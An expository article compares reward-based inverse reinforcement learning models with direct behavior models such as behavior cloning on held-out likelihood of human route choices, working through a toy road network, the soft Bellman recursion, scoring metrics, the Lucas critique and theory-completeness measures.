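# Reward-based models versus direct behavior models on held-out likelihood of human trajectories

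## Two kinds of behavior model and how held-out likelihood scores them

A behavior model predicts what a person will do in a given situation, usually by assigning a probability to each possible action. The two broad kinds are reward-based models and direct behavior models. A reward-based model treats behavior as goal-directed. It contains a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which uses those numbers to predict behavior by working out where each action leads. A direct behavior model is a function from situation to action, now often a neural network, that researchers fit to records of what people did, without a reward function or a planner.

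The reward function is rarely known in advance. Inferring it from observed behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in computer science, and economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice". *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives examples from several fields. Labor economists try to infer workers' preferences from their choices between job offers, health researchers try to infer how physicians weigh risk against benefit in treatment decisions, and engineers try to infer what expert drivers are optimizing in traffic. In all these cases, the records contain situations and actions but not the reward.

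That leaves prediction as the obvious check. Researchers set aside some of the records before fitting the model, then compute the probability that the fitted model assigns to them. A direct model can be checked the same way. If a neural network with no goal in it assigns the set-aside behavior a higher probability than the reward-based model does, then either the inferred reward is wrong, another part of the model is at fault, or the comparison doesn't test the reward. A small road network is enough to introduce most of the tools needed to tell these explanations apart.

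### A network with three routes

A driver wants to get from A to B. One road goes there directly and takes ten minutes. Another road takes four minutes to reach a junction, J, where the driver can take either a north road or a south road to B. Each of those takes six minutes.

The state is the driver's current position, and the destination is fixed for the whole trip. Route researchers often use the road link the car is on as the state. An action is a choice of road from the current position. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions, for example "at A, the road to J; at J, the north road". A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so "two thirds of drivers at A head for J, and half of those at J go north" is a complete policy for this network. The reward is a number for each action in each state. If drivers care only about time and each minute lowers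 the reward by 0.5, the direct road has a reward of −5, the road to J has −2, and the roads from J to B have −3 each. Rewards add up along a trajectory, so all three routes total −5.

A planner that always chose the highest total would face a three-way tie here. On a real network, it would give probability zero to every route except the best one. But studies have repeatedly found that the routes people choose deviate considerably from the shortest path, as Zhao and Liang (2022) point out in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*. So the planner needs to account for noise, usually with a soft-optimal policy, which makes better actions more probable but gives every feasible action a nonzero probability.

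### The soft Bellman recursion

Three equations define the soft-optimal policy. Here r is the reward, s′ is the state that follows, and "log" is the natural logarithm throughout:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + expected V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q, the value of an action, is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. V, the value of a state, combines the values of all the actions available there using the log-sum-exp, a smoothed version of the maximum. The last line turns these values into probabilities. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review by Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), gives a more general version with a discount factor that multiplies future value and a scale that divides Q, where a larger scale makes choices noisier.

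The calculation for the toy network starts at the destination, where V is zero, and works backwards. At J both roads have Q = −3, so V(J) = log(2e⁻³) = −2.31. This is higher than −3 because, under this model, having two equally good options instead of one raises V by log 2, or 0.69. At A, the road to J has Q = −2 − 2.31 = −4.31 and the direct road has Q = −5, so V(A) = −3.90. The probabilities are then two thirds for J and one third for the direct road, and since the two roads from J are equally likely, each of the three routes has probability one third.

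Now suppose roadworks add two minutes to the south road, so that its reward drops to −4. V(J) falls to −2.69, and the model predicts that 73% of drivers at J will go north. The predicted share of drivers at A who head for J also falls, from 67% to 58%. The roads leaving A are unchanged, but the planner carries a change in one place back to the decisions that lead there.

The equations also have a neat consequence for whole routes. Each action probability equals exp(r + V(s′) − V(s)), and when one multiplies these along a route, every V in the middle cancels. What remains is

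P(route) = exp(total reward − V(start)).

Routes with equal reward get equal probability, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by e, about 2.7. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) derives this exponential formula for deterministic networks. It considers the distributions over paths that match the average features of the observed trips (miles of each road type, counts of each kind of turn) and selects the one with the highest entropy, which adds no other preference among paths.

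They also used a picture much like the one above, with three equally good routes, two of which share a first leg, to show the effect of a different planner. In an older type of model, the probability of an action depends on the value of the *best* route that follows it. Heading for J then ties with taking the direct road, because the second good route beyond J adds nothing. The direct road gets 50%, and the two routes through J get 25% each. Both models have the same reward, so their predictions differ only because they make different assumptions about noise.

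### Two literatures, one formula

Transport researchers derived the same recursion differently. In the recursive logit model from *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013), a driver picks one link after another, and each option's utility (the economists' term for reward) includes a random term known to the driver but not to the researcher. If these terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which the largest of several draws is also Gumbel, the expected value of the best option is exactly a log-sum-exp. Fosgerau and colleagues showed that choosing link by link in this way is equivalent to making a single standard logit choice among all possible paths, of which there are infinitely many because the model allows loops.

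In the maximum-entropy derivation, the agent randomizes deliberately because its objective includes a bonus for the entropy of its policy, and there is no hidden random term. Kang proves that both derivations give the same Q, policy and distribution of trajectories if the Gumbel terms are independent with unit scale and mean zero and the entropy bonus has weight one. A different mean would shift every Q by the same constant and leave the policy unchanged. Mai and Jaillet (2020) had already established the equivalence in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, both for inferring rewards and for planning with them. We therefore cannot distinguish a driver influenced by hidden random terms from one who randomizes deliberately, however many situations and actions we record.

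For road networks, the match requires a few more conditions, which Tran and colleagues list. Actions must lead where they are meant to, rewards must add up along the route, the trip must be certain to reach the destination and end there, and no loop may be so attractive that the sum over paths becomes infinite. With discounting or chance events, the recursion still works, but the route formula no longer holds as written. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation for chance events. Variants of the recursive logit can also break the match. In *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015) let the noise scale differ from link to link, which changes the path probabilities. They did so because the basic model is too rigid about how drivers substitute one route for another.

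The two fields also fit the reward in the same way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) compares the causal-entropy form of IRL, which handles chance events properly, with the nested fixed-point method that the economist John Rust developed in the 1980s. Both search for the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, both also follow the same gradient, which is the feature count in the real trips minus the expected count under the model. If real drivers make fewer left turns than the model predicts, the weight on left turns goes down. Each gradient step requires solving the whole recursion again.

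### Models with no reward in them

Behavior cloning is the plainest direct model. Zhao and Liang, who fitted one to taxi trips in Shanghai, cut each trip into separate triples of state s, action a and context c, where the context includes the destination, and trained a neural network to maximize

Σ log π(a | s, c)

over all the triples. This is ordinary supervised learning. On the toy network, if 60 of 90 recorded drivers at A headed for J, the cloned policy gives that action two thirds. It needs no minutes and no map to do so. For the same reason the roadworks on the south road leave its prediction at A untouched, unless travel times are among its inputs and the records include enough variation in them for the network to learn their effect.

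This objective, the log-likelihood of the observed actions, is the same one that Sanghvi and colleagues identify in IRL. Maximum-likelihood IRL and behavior cloning therefore maximize the same quantity but search over different sets of policies. IRL is limited to policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in a chosen family, while cloning can use any policy the network can represent. The limit on IRL is real only if the reward family is restricted, because if any reward is allowed, every policy is soft-optimal for some reward.

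A sequence model predicts the next action from the entire history, π(a | everything so far, c), using a recurrent network or a transformer. This helps when the current position leaves out relevant information. For example, a driver who has just passed up the faster of two roads may be avoiding tolls, and will probably do so again three junctions later, but a cloned policy whose state is only the current link can't use that earlier choice. A reward-based model can also include the history in its state, but its planner must then solve the recursion over a vastly larger set of states. As Tran and colleagues note, a sequence model doesn't guarantee that the predicted links connect or that the trip reaches its destination unless the designer builds that in.

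Adversarial methods fall somewhere between the two kinds. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), due to Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, one network is a policy that generates trips while a second network, the discriminator, learns to separate generated moves from real ones. Training pushes the policy towards moves that the discriminator classifies as real. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) has the same layout but gives the discriminator a special form,

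D = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

in which f consists of a reward term and a correction for the value of the next state. At the theoretical optimum, f equals Q − V for the optimal policy, so that exp f *is* the soft-optimal policy. Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019) show in *Understanding the Relation Between Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Behaviour Cloning* that AIRL belongs to a general IRL framework which Ho and Ermon had laid out.

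In practice, training only approaches the optimum, so it matters whether a study scores the policy network or the learned reward. Researchers who report a score for AIRL have usually scored the policy network. Zhao and Liang, for example, take their link probabilities from that network's output and do not solve a recursion for the learned reward. A good score then reflects the quality of a neural policy that was trained using a reward. Scoring the reward itself would require freezing it, planning from it and evaluating the resulting policy.

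### The log score

The held-out log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to trajectories outside its training data. For one trajectory it is the sum over its decisions,

log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … ,

and one can report it per trajectory, as this sum averaged over trips, or per decision, dividing by the number of decisions. Chance events along the way would add terms of their own, but if both models assume the same environment these terms are identical and drop out of the comparison. The likelihood gap is the direct model's figure minus the reward-based model's figure on the same data, so a positive gap means that the direct model predicts better.

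Small differences in mean log-probability per decision can add up to large differences over a whole trip. On a trip of 20 link choices, a mean of −0.10 per choice sums to −2.0, so the model gives the driver's exact route a probability of exp(−2.0), or 13.5%. A mean of −0.15 sums to −3.0, which gives a probability of 5.0%. The probability of a typical single choice is similar under the two models, at 90.5% and 86.1%, but the first makes the whole route 2.7 times as probable as the second does. Over 60 links, the same gap of 0.05 per decision would amount to a factor of 20.

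The average also doesn't show where the models differ. Most links on a road network have one sensible continuation, which any decent model will predict with near certainty. If 18 of the 20 choices are like that, the whole difference comes from two junctions, where one model gave the true turn a probability of about 37% and the other 22%. The drawback of per-trajectory figures is that they grow with the length of the trip. Zhao and Liang report per-trajectory averages, and they kept only trips of 15 links or more, partly because about 80% of the shorter trips followed the shortest path and the models hardly differed on them. A per-trajectory score from such a data set is hardly comparable with one from a city where trips are half as long.

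The logarithm is useful because a model cannot improve its expected score by misstating the odds. Suppose two thirds of drivers at A head for J and the rest take the direct road. A model that predicts two thirds for J scores −0.64 per decision on average. A model that predicts 90% scores −0.84, because it gives the direct road a probability of only 10%. A model that predicts 100% scores minus infinity as soon as one driver does otherwise. No model given only the position and the destination can beat −0.64 in the long run, so a score below zero does not by itself indicate a fault.

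### What the other metrics measure

The model that predicts two thirds and the one that predicts 90% have the same most likely action, and both are right about it two times in three, so accuracy cannot separate them. The route match rate has the same limitation, because it compares only the single most probable route with the route the driver took. Ziebart and colleagues report the share of distance in common and the percentage of trips with at least 90% in common. These measures suit a navigation aid that needs one good guess, but they don't reflect the probabilities the model gives to other routes. In the same comparison, the maximum-entropy model beat the older action-by-action model by only 1.5 percentage points of shared distance, while its log-probability per path was higher by 1.06, a factor of almost three in probability. The paper describes the log-probability results in one place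 as covering training paths and in another as covering withheld ones.

Match rates have the advantage that they can be computed for every model. Some route models produce a best path but no probabilities, so Ziebart and colleagues could not report a log score for two of the models they compared with their own. Other models assign probability only to a short list of candidate routes. Zhao and Liang gave their path-based models the five shortest paths for each pair of origin and destination, so any other route has probability zero. They report no log score for these models either. Two log scores are comparable only if both models spread their probability over the same set of possible trips.

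Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a generated route into a real one. Zhao and Liang divide this count by the length of the real route, cap the result at one, and keep the closest match when several test drivers made the same journey. A model that sends every driver from A to B down the direct road therefore gets a perfect edit distance as long as one test driver went that way, even if everyone else went through J. Its log score in that case is minus infinity, because it gives the route through J zero probability. Zhao and Liang also use the BLEU score, borrowed from machine translation, which measures how many short runs of links the generated and real routes share, and the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares how often each route occurs in the generated and real sets. The Jensen-Shannon distance would penalize the model that sends everyone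 down the direct road, but it compares the trips as a set and does not measure whether each driver got the right route.

In driving research, a car's position is continuous, and the common metric is displacement error, the distance in meters between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over the next few seconds. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle two meters to the left and half pass it two meters to the right, a prediction of "left" is off by either zero or four meters, which averages to two. A prediction of "straight into the obstacle" is always off by two meters, so it has the same average error and a lower average squared error. It would get a very poor log score, however, because no driver takes that path.

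The log score doesn't measure what a model does after its own mistakes, because it always scores the next action from a state that a real driver reached. A cloned policy that strays onto an unfamiliar street may then make worse mistakes, a problem Tran and colleagues regard as the central weakness of behavior cloning. Only metrics on generated trips will show this problem.

### The same inputs for both models

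A likelihood gap is evidence about rewards and planners only if the two models had the same information, which is hard to arrange. In Zhao and Liang's comparison, the recursive logit received the length and type of each link and the direction of each turn. The neural models also received the shortest distance from the current link to the destination, the number of links and turns on that shortest path, and the mix of road types along it. Zhao and Liang argue that the recursive logit takes such quantities into account implicitly, since they are sums of link and turn features along a path and its planner computes such sums. This is partly right, but the recursive logit gives a link the same reward whatever the destination, while the neural models can weigh a residential street differently near the end of a trip. If the neural models score better, the cause may be the missing planner, the nonlinear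 network or the extra inputs, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

The extra inputs also make the two kinds of model harder to distinguish. Zhao and Liang computed one of these inputs, the shortest distance to the destination, with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A direct model that takes this distance as an input uses the result of a planner, even though it doesn't contain one.

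Unequal information can also favor the reward-based model. Its planner uses the road map, so it assigns no probability to turns that do not exist. A cloned policy without the map has to learn which turns are possible from the trips, and it loses a little likelihood at every junction where it has seen too few of them. Masking the impossible turns for both models removes that difference. Similarly, if a sequence model can use the last ten links and the reward-based model only the current one, part of the likelihood gap comes from the extra trip history.

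## Three readings of a loss to a black-box predictor

Suppose both models had the same trips and the same inputs, the test set is large, and the neural network still gives the held-out trips a higher probability than the reward-based model does. Researchers have drawn three conclusions from such results. Some treat the result as evidence against the inferred reward. Others think it has little bearing on the reward, because a reward is meant to explain behavior and to predict it when conditions change, and more trips from the same transport network test neither. Economists and psychologists have developed a third approach, which uses the gap between the models to measure what the reward-based model leaves out and to help decide what to add. The same researchers often argue for more than one of these positions.

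### The loss as evidence against the reward

If a direct model predicts held-out data better, people's behavior contains a regularity that the reward-based model misses. Unless the fit was run badly, the reward-based model is misspecified, meaning that no reward in the chosen family reproduces what people do when combined with the chosen planner. The fitting procedure then picks the reward that comes closest. If changing a reward weight happens to imitate the missed regularity, the procedure will change it, and the researcher will mistake a fault in the planner for a preference.

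This can happen even in the network with three ten-minute routes. Suppose real drivers judge the road to J only by the best route beyond it, as in the older type of planner, so half of them take the direct road and a quarter take each route through J. A researcher who assumes the soft-optimal planner and a reward based only on minutes will predict one third for each route, whatever weight she gives to a minute. A cloned policy beats her model by 0.06 per trip. If she then lets the reward include a penalty for passing through a junction, the best-fitting penalty is 0.69, worth about 1.4 minutes of driving, and it closes the gap completely. But the penalty only cancels the log 2 that her planner adds for having two good roads beyond J, and the drivers don't actually dislike junctions.

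The mistake shows up when the network changes. If the city closes the south road, the real drivers still split evenly between J and the direct road, because the best route through J is as good as before. The fitted model predicts that only a third of them will head for J, because it has lost the bonus for a second road but kept the penalty. The original gap reflected a real fault in the model, which the extra reward term hid.

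Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, make a sharper version of the argument. The true reward is usually unknown, so a bad prediction could come from a wrong reward or from the planner. In a game with a score, researchers can give the model the reward and test the planner alone. Laidlaw and Dragan did this in the cooking game Overcooked and found that the soft-optimal policy, which they call Boltzmann rationality, predicted real players no better than random guessing. If this planner can't explain behavior even when given the reward, they argue, "it will be impossible to infer the correct reward" from behavior alone.

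They illustrate the fault with a commuter who has three routes to work. Route B has the highest reward, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. A soft-optimal model with the correct reward still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of earlier ones. A researcher who didn't know the reward could make the model fit only by raising the reward of route A. She would then report that the commuter likes something about route A, when the explanation may be habit.

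"Impossible" is probably too strong. The fitting procedure moves away from the correct reward only if another reward in the family fits better, and some regularities in behavior don't make any other reward fit better. In the toy network with roadworks, a weight of 0.5 per minute sends 73% of drivers at J north. Suppose that each driver has a fixed habit, so that 73% always go north and 27% always go south. These habits don't change the feature counts that IRL matches, so the fitted weight is still 0.5. But a sequence model that has seen each driver's earlier trips will predict nearly every turn and beat the reward-based model by almost 0.58 per decision at J, about ten times the gap in the junction example. Whether 0.5 describes these drivers well depends on how they would respond to a change in travel times, which the size of the gap doesn't show.

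Even so, a wrong model of the person can distort the inferred reward in many ways. In a 2017 essay on misspecification in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans divide these into mistakes about the actions open to a person, about what the person knows, and about long-term plans. If someone walks to a cafe without knowing it has closed, a model that assumes full knowledge infers that she wanted a walk, not a drink. Similarly, a model that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps forgetting and resetting his passwords intends to reset them.

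They also ran a simulation with an imaginary procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. The model infers how much finishing is worth to her, relative to a fixed cost of doing the work. Since delay brings a small extra cost, a fully rational agent would either do the work on the first day or never do it. Alice waits until the last possible day. After six days of waiting, an IRL model with the usual noisy-optimal planner assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she then did the work on the last day, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of her reward returned to roughly where it had started. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and rewards extra weight, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

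A black box trained on records of other procrastinators would have predicted Alice better than the noisy-optimal model did. In her case, the model with the lower likelihood would also have had a badly wrong reward, as people who treat a loss to a black box as evidence against the reward would expect.

The main reply, from the same essay, uses the example of a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but Steinhardt and Evans point out that small errors elsewhere in it could bring its accuracy below 99%. The same problem can arise with the log score. If the enjoyment model gives the boring task a probability of 99% each day, its total log score over the 100 days is −5.6. A model with the right goal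 whose probabilities for the actual choices are slightly too low, at 94% each day, scores worse, with a total of −6.2.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a model that understands the goal should also predict the details better, such as *how* someone studies for an exam, and so get a better log score. They call this reasonable but doubt that it can be relied on, citing language modeling. Researchers built language models based on the linguistic theory that sentences have a tree structure, but models that treated text as a chain of words predicted the next word better. The tree structure matters mostly in rare sentences with long or nested dependencies, so getting those right improves the average score only slightly. By analogy, a correct account of someone's plans may matter at only a few decisions. In the example of the boring task, the enjoyment model loses 4.6 of its 5.6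 points on the last day. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving special attention to predictions like that one, which depend closely on the reward.

A tie with the black box isn't reassuring either. Laidlaw and Dragan note that an unrestricted reward can fit any policy, and so loses the advantages of a reward-based model. The junction penalty is a small example of how this starts. Tran and colleagues warn that on real roads, a flexible reward can absorb recording errors, alternatives that were not open to the traveler, and congestion. Absorbing these would improve the likelihood but make the reward harder to interpret. So a clean loss is good evidence of misspecification somewhere in the reward-based model, but much weaker evidence about the reward itself.

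### The loss as weak evidence about the reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the classic reason for wanting a reward when they called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). In the toy network, one number, the penalty per minute of travel, determines behavior at every junction and for every destination, whereas a policy needs separate probabilities for each pair of position and destination. In a city with 10,000 road links, that could be 100 million pairs. If a road closes, the penalty may well stay the same, but the old policy still sends drivers towards the closed road.

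On this account, held-out likelihood tests the wrong thing. It measures how well a model predicts more trips from the same population on the same network, which a direct model can do well from observed trips alone. The reward is supposed to help in places where there are no trips yet.

Economists have a famous version of this argument, known as the Lucas critique after Robert Lucas's essay of 1976. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, was writing about the large statistical models that economists used both to forecast the economy and to compare government policies. In outline, such a model is an equation

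next state = F(current state, policy, θ, random shock),

and economists estimated the parameters θ from historical data. Lucas's point was that F and θ summarize the decisions of consumers and firms, who do what seems best given what they expect to happen. When the government adopts a new policy rule, people have reason to expect something different and to decide differently. The parameters then change as well, so a simulation of the new policy with the old parameters is misleading.

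One of his examples is consumption. According to a theory of Milton Friedman's, people spend a fixed share k of their permanent income, which is roughly the income they expect in the long run, and mostly ignore temporary ups and downs. A statistician who observes only current income, and regresses spending on it, will get a slope of

k × Var(permanent) / (Var(permanent) + Var(temporary)).

If k is 0.9 and the two kinds of variation are equally large, the slope is 0.45. The regression forecasts spending well as long as incomes keep fluctuating in the same way. If a new policy removes the temporary fluctuations, the slope rises to 0.9, although nobody's preferences have changed. The old equation then predicts only half of the response to a change in income. A cloned route policy has the same problem, because its probabilities reflect the current tolls and travel times even if neither is among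 its inputs.

Lucas distinguished this from ordinary estimation error. His argument concerns how true behavior differs before and after a policy change. Even a direct model that matched current behavior perfectly, and therefore got the best possible held-out score, could fail after the change.

Lucas also thought forecasters' own habits supported him. They rarely used data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and shifted an equation's intercept when its recent errors all ran in the same direction. These adjustments improved forecasts, and they make sense if the parameters drift over time. But if the parameters drift in a random walk, errors in the next forecast can be small even when uncertainty about the long run is unlimited. Lucas concluded that the features behind success in short-term forecasting are "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation".

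Tran and colleagues apply a similar standard to travel. They hold that a model can match observed paths without recovering preferences, and that what a model needs to learn depends on the question. A policy is enough to predict trips. Interpreting behavior requires utility parameters that the data can identify, or a reward that has proved stable across several settings. Predicting the effect of a toll or a closure may also require a model of how travelers slow each other down. Tran and colleagues accept held-out trips as evidence about prediction for the same population, network and kinds of action. Before believing that a model has recovered preferences, they ask for interventions, or data in which the researcher knows the true parameters.

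This standard is equally demanding for IRL and behavior cloning. Tran and colleagues add that a reward that reproduces current behavior may not credibly predict the effects of a toll or a closure, and they describe the transport evidence on real interventions and transfer between networks as limited. Someone who discounts a loss on held-out trips because they expect the reward to transfer is therefore relying on a second test that few researchers have run.

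There is also a theoretical problem, which Ng and Russell identified in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Its abstract describes "degeneracy" as a key issue, meaning that many different rewards make the same observed policy optimal. In the toy network, the road to J could have a reward of −1 instead of −2, and each road beyond it −4 instead of −3. Every route would still total −5, so the two rewards would predict the same behavior and no number of observed trips could distinguish them. Their predictions would differ if the city opened a second four-minute road from A that joined the north road just past J. If both models gave the new road −2, the original reward would make the new route exactly as likely as the direct road, while the altered reward would make it only 37% as likely.

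A reward that depends only on minutes would rule out the altered version, which is one reason to keep the reward family small. Without such a restriction, the data have to come from more than one environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward transfers to any new environment. They require observing at least two people with the same reward in sufficiently different environments. With only one person, the paper's guarantee covers only small changes to the environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same limitation by letting the learner choose the environments in which people demonstrate the task. So Ng and Russell's claim applies to the true reward, and a reward inferred from one road network may not have the same advantages.

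In another reply, *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) accept Lucas's logic but dispute how much it matters in practice, and they treat his critique as a hypothesis to test. Equations fitted to past behavior could survive a policy change if the change was too small to matter or if people really do follow a fixed rule of thumb. Models built on optimizing agents could break down if they misdescribe what people want, the limits people face, or how people form expectations. Estrella and Fuhrer compared both kinds of equation for inflation and output in the United States between 1966 and 1997, a period when the Federal Reserve changed how it conducted policy. The backward-looking equations explained 81% and 90% of the variation, while the forward-looking ones explained essentially none, though Estrella and Fuhrer caution that this measure isn't entirely suited to the way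 they estimated the forward-looking equations. They also present evidence that some of the forward-looking models were less stable when policy changed.

The closure of the south road in the junction example works the same way. The fitted reward predicts that a third of drivers will head for J, while the cloned policy, which doesn't account for the closure, still predicts one half at A and is right. It is right by luck, because these drivers happen to ignore how many good routes lie beyond J. A researcher can't know in advance whether real drivers do the same, and has to check. Estrella and Fuhrer admit that their own checks are limited, since a model that stayed accurate through past changes may still fail after a future one.

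Steinhardt and Evans raise a problem that a successful transfer test would not solve. Their example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or expects to relapse. A reward function that assigns value to smoking predicts Bob's behavior correctly in a wide range of hypothetical situations, but that doesn't show that he values smoking, and an assistant that offered him cigarettes at random moments would not be helping him. They conclude that predicting people's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning their values. This supports people who give held-out likelihood little weight, but the same problem applies to the test they usually propose instead, which is prediction under change.

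### The gap as a measure of what is missing

The first two positions use the comparison to test the reward. Several groups in economics and psychology instead use a black-box predictor to measure how much of people's behavior is predictable at all, because a model's score is hard to interpret without that figure. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) gives the example of a theory that wages depend on knowledge and skill. If wages rise with education, the theory has passed a test, but that result doesn't show whether another theory could predict wages much better.

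The paper calls this missing quantity completeness, meaning how close a theory's performance comes to the best achievable in the domain. That limit varies greatly between domains. Known features predict the motion of the planets very well but leave most of the movement of stock prices unexplained, so an error that would be very poor in astronomy could be close to the best possible in finance. The ceiling of −0.64 per decision at A is a limit of the same kind.

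Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) quantified the idea in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*. They define a theory's completeness as its improvement over a naive baseline, expressed as a share of the largest possible improvement, which they estimate with machine learning. They applied the measure to the values people put on lotteries, the first moves people make in an unfamiliar game, and people's attempts to produce random sequences, and found that existing theories varied considerably in completeness.

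If a theory captures nearly all the variation that its inputs can predict, a better theory with the same inputs can improve predictions only slightly, so researchers should look for new inputs. If it captures only a small part, the inputs contain predictive information that the theory doesn't use. For a route model, the first case might call for collecting data on traffic lights, and the second for improving the planner.

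This approach allows for the black box winning by only a small margin. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several problems in which economic models were nearly complete, including the valuation of simple lotteries, choices between risky options, and average cooperation rates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Such a near-tie suggests that the model has missed no important regularity in the data. These cases are some evidence that reward-based models don't have to lose to neural networks, though most of them involve one-off choices, and none involves anything like planning a trip through a city.

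Psychologists have also used the black box to find the particular decisions that a theory gets wrong. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths explain why the raw data are a poor guide to these decisions in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019). Any single choice contains noise, so a wrong prediction may reflect a fault in the theory or just an unusual choice. With enough data, a neural network's predictions can estimate the underlying pattern better than the data themselves, and the researcher can revise the theory where its predictions differ from the network's. They tried this on the Moral Machine data set, which records many people's judgments about moral dilemmas. Rational choice models already predicted these judgments well, but comparing them with the network still revealed shortcomings in the models. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) uses a reasoning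 model for most of the revision, because doing it by hand takes a lot of work.

In the junction example, this method would quickly find where the minutes-only model goes wrong. The two models agree at J, so the entire gap of 0.06 comes from the decision at A, where the cloned policy sends half the drivers to J and the reward-based model sends two thirds. The method would not explain the disagreement, because a dislike of junctions and a planner that overvalues extra routes both produce it. Either repair closes the gap completely, but only repairing the planner gives the right answer after the south road closes.

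The whole approach has the same difficulty, because a repair counts as successful when it moves the model's predictions closer to the black box's, and the easiest way to do that is to make the model more flexible. Economists have proposed measures to discourage this. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) recommends reporting completeness together with restrictiveness, the extent to which a theory rules out imaginable patterns of behavior that don't occur. A theory that could fit any data set would have perfect completeness and no restrictiveness. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that the original measure scores a theory by its best possible fit, and proposes a version that lowers the score of a theory with many badly fitting parameter settings.

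*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* also sets out the prior expectation that economic models will be less predictive than flexible algorithms, more restrictive, and more portable to new settings. If that is right, some gap is normal for a portable model, and a researcher who keeps adding terms until the gap is gone may lose the portability. The neural network's score is also only a lower bound on the best achievable score, so a weak or badly trained network will make the reward-based model look nearly complete when both have missed the same pattern.

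### Where the positions part

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can investigate, starting with where a given gap comes from. If it comes mostly from individual habits that leave the feature counts unchanged, the inferred reward may be unaffected. If it comes from a planner that misjudges the future, as in Alice's case, the reward is probably wrong. If it comes from something the reward should have included, such as tolls, the fix is simple. People who treat every loss as evidence against the reward tend to be thinking of the planner case.

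It is also unclear how often the gap would remain if both models had the same data and inputs. Laidlaw and Dragan observe that imitation learning needs a lot of data from the environment in which it will make predictions, whereas reward-based models often learn a few parameters from little data. The winner may therefore depend on the number of trips. A network that loses after 100 trips and wins after 100,000 shows that a regularity exists, but it doesn't help a planner who has only 100. The result may also depend on extra inputs, like those of the neural models in Zhao and Liang's comparison.

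Whether the more accurate model is also the more useful one seems to depend on the use. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) ran simulations with a robot car and a simulated human driver. The car sometimes drove better when it planned with wrong reward-based predictions than with a black box's predictions, partly because the errors made up for a weakness in the car's planner. It would be risky to count on such errors, but the result shows that a model with higher likelihood can be less useful in practice.

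Whether inferred rewards transfer matters most to people who discount losses on held-out trips. A modest loss on trips before a road closure is reasonable to accept if the reward-based model predicts traffic after the closure better than a cloned policy does. Otherwise, that loss is the only measured difference between the two models, and it favors the black box. A transfer test would also help in choosing between fixes to a model, because two changes that close the gap equally well on old trips, like the two in the junction example, can make different predictions about a new road.

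## What a likelihood gap can consist of

A penalty for passing through a junction closed the gap in the three-route network, even though the drivers did not dislike junctions. More generally, if the reward can be any function of state and action, every policy that gives all actions positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. The proof is short and narrows down the possible sources of a likelihood gap.

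### A reward for every policy

Let π be any such policy, and let γ be a discount factor below one. Choose any function V of the state. It need not have anything to do with what people want. Then define

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where E averages over the states that may follow. If the planner uses V as its value function, the soft Bellman recursion gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] = log π(a | s) + V(s).

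The log-sum-exp of these Q values is V(s) + log Σₐ π(a | s), which equals V(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So V solves the recursion, and the soft-optimal policy, exp(Q − V), is π.

The recursion might still have a second solution that leads to a different policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, rule this out. Let g(s) be the amount by which another solution exceeds V at state s. Substituting it into the recursion gives

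exp g(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) exp(γ E[g(s′)]).

At the state where g is smallest, the right-hand side is at least exp(γ min g), so min g is at least γ min g. If γ is below one, min g therefore can't be negative. By the same argument at the state where g is largest, max g can't be positive, so g is zero everywhere. On a road network without discounting, γ is one and V has to be zero at the destination. The result still holds if the policy is certain to reach it.

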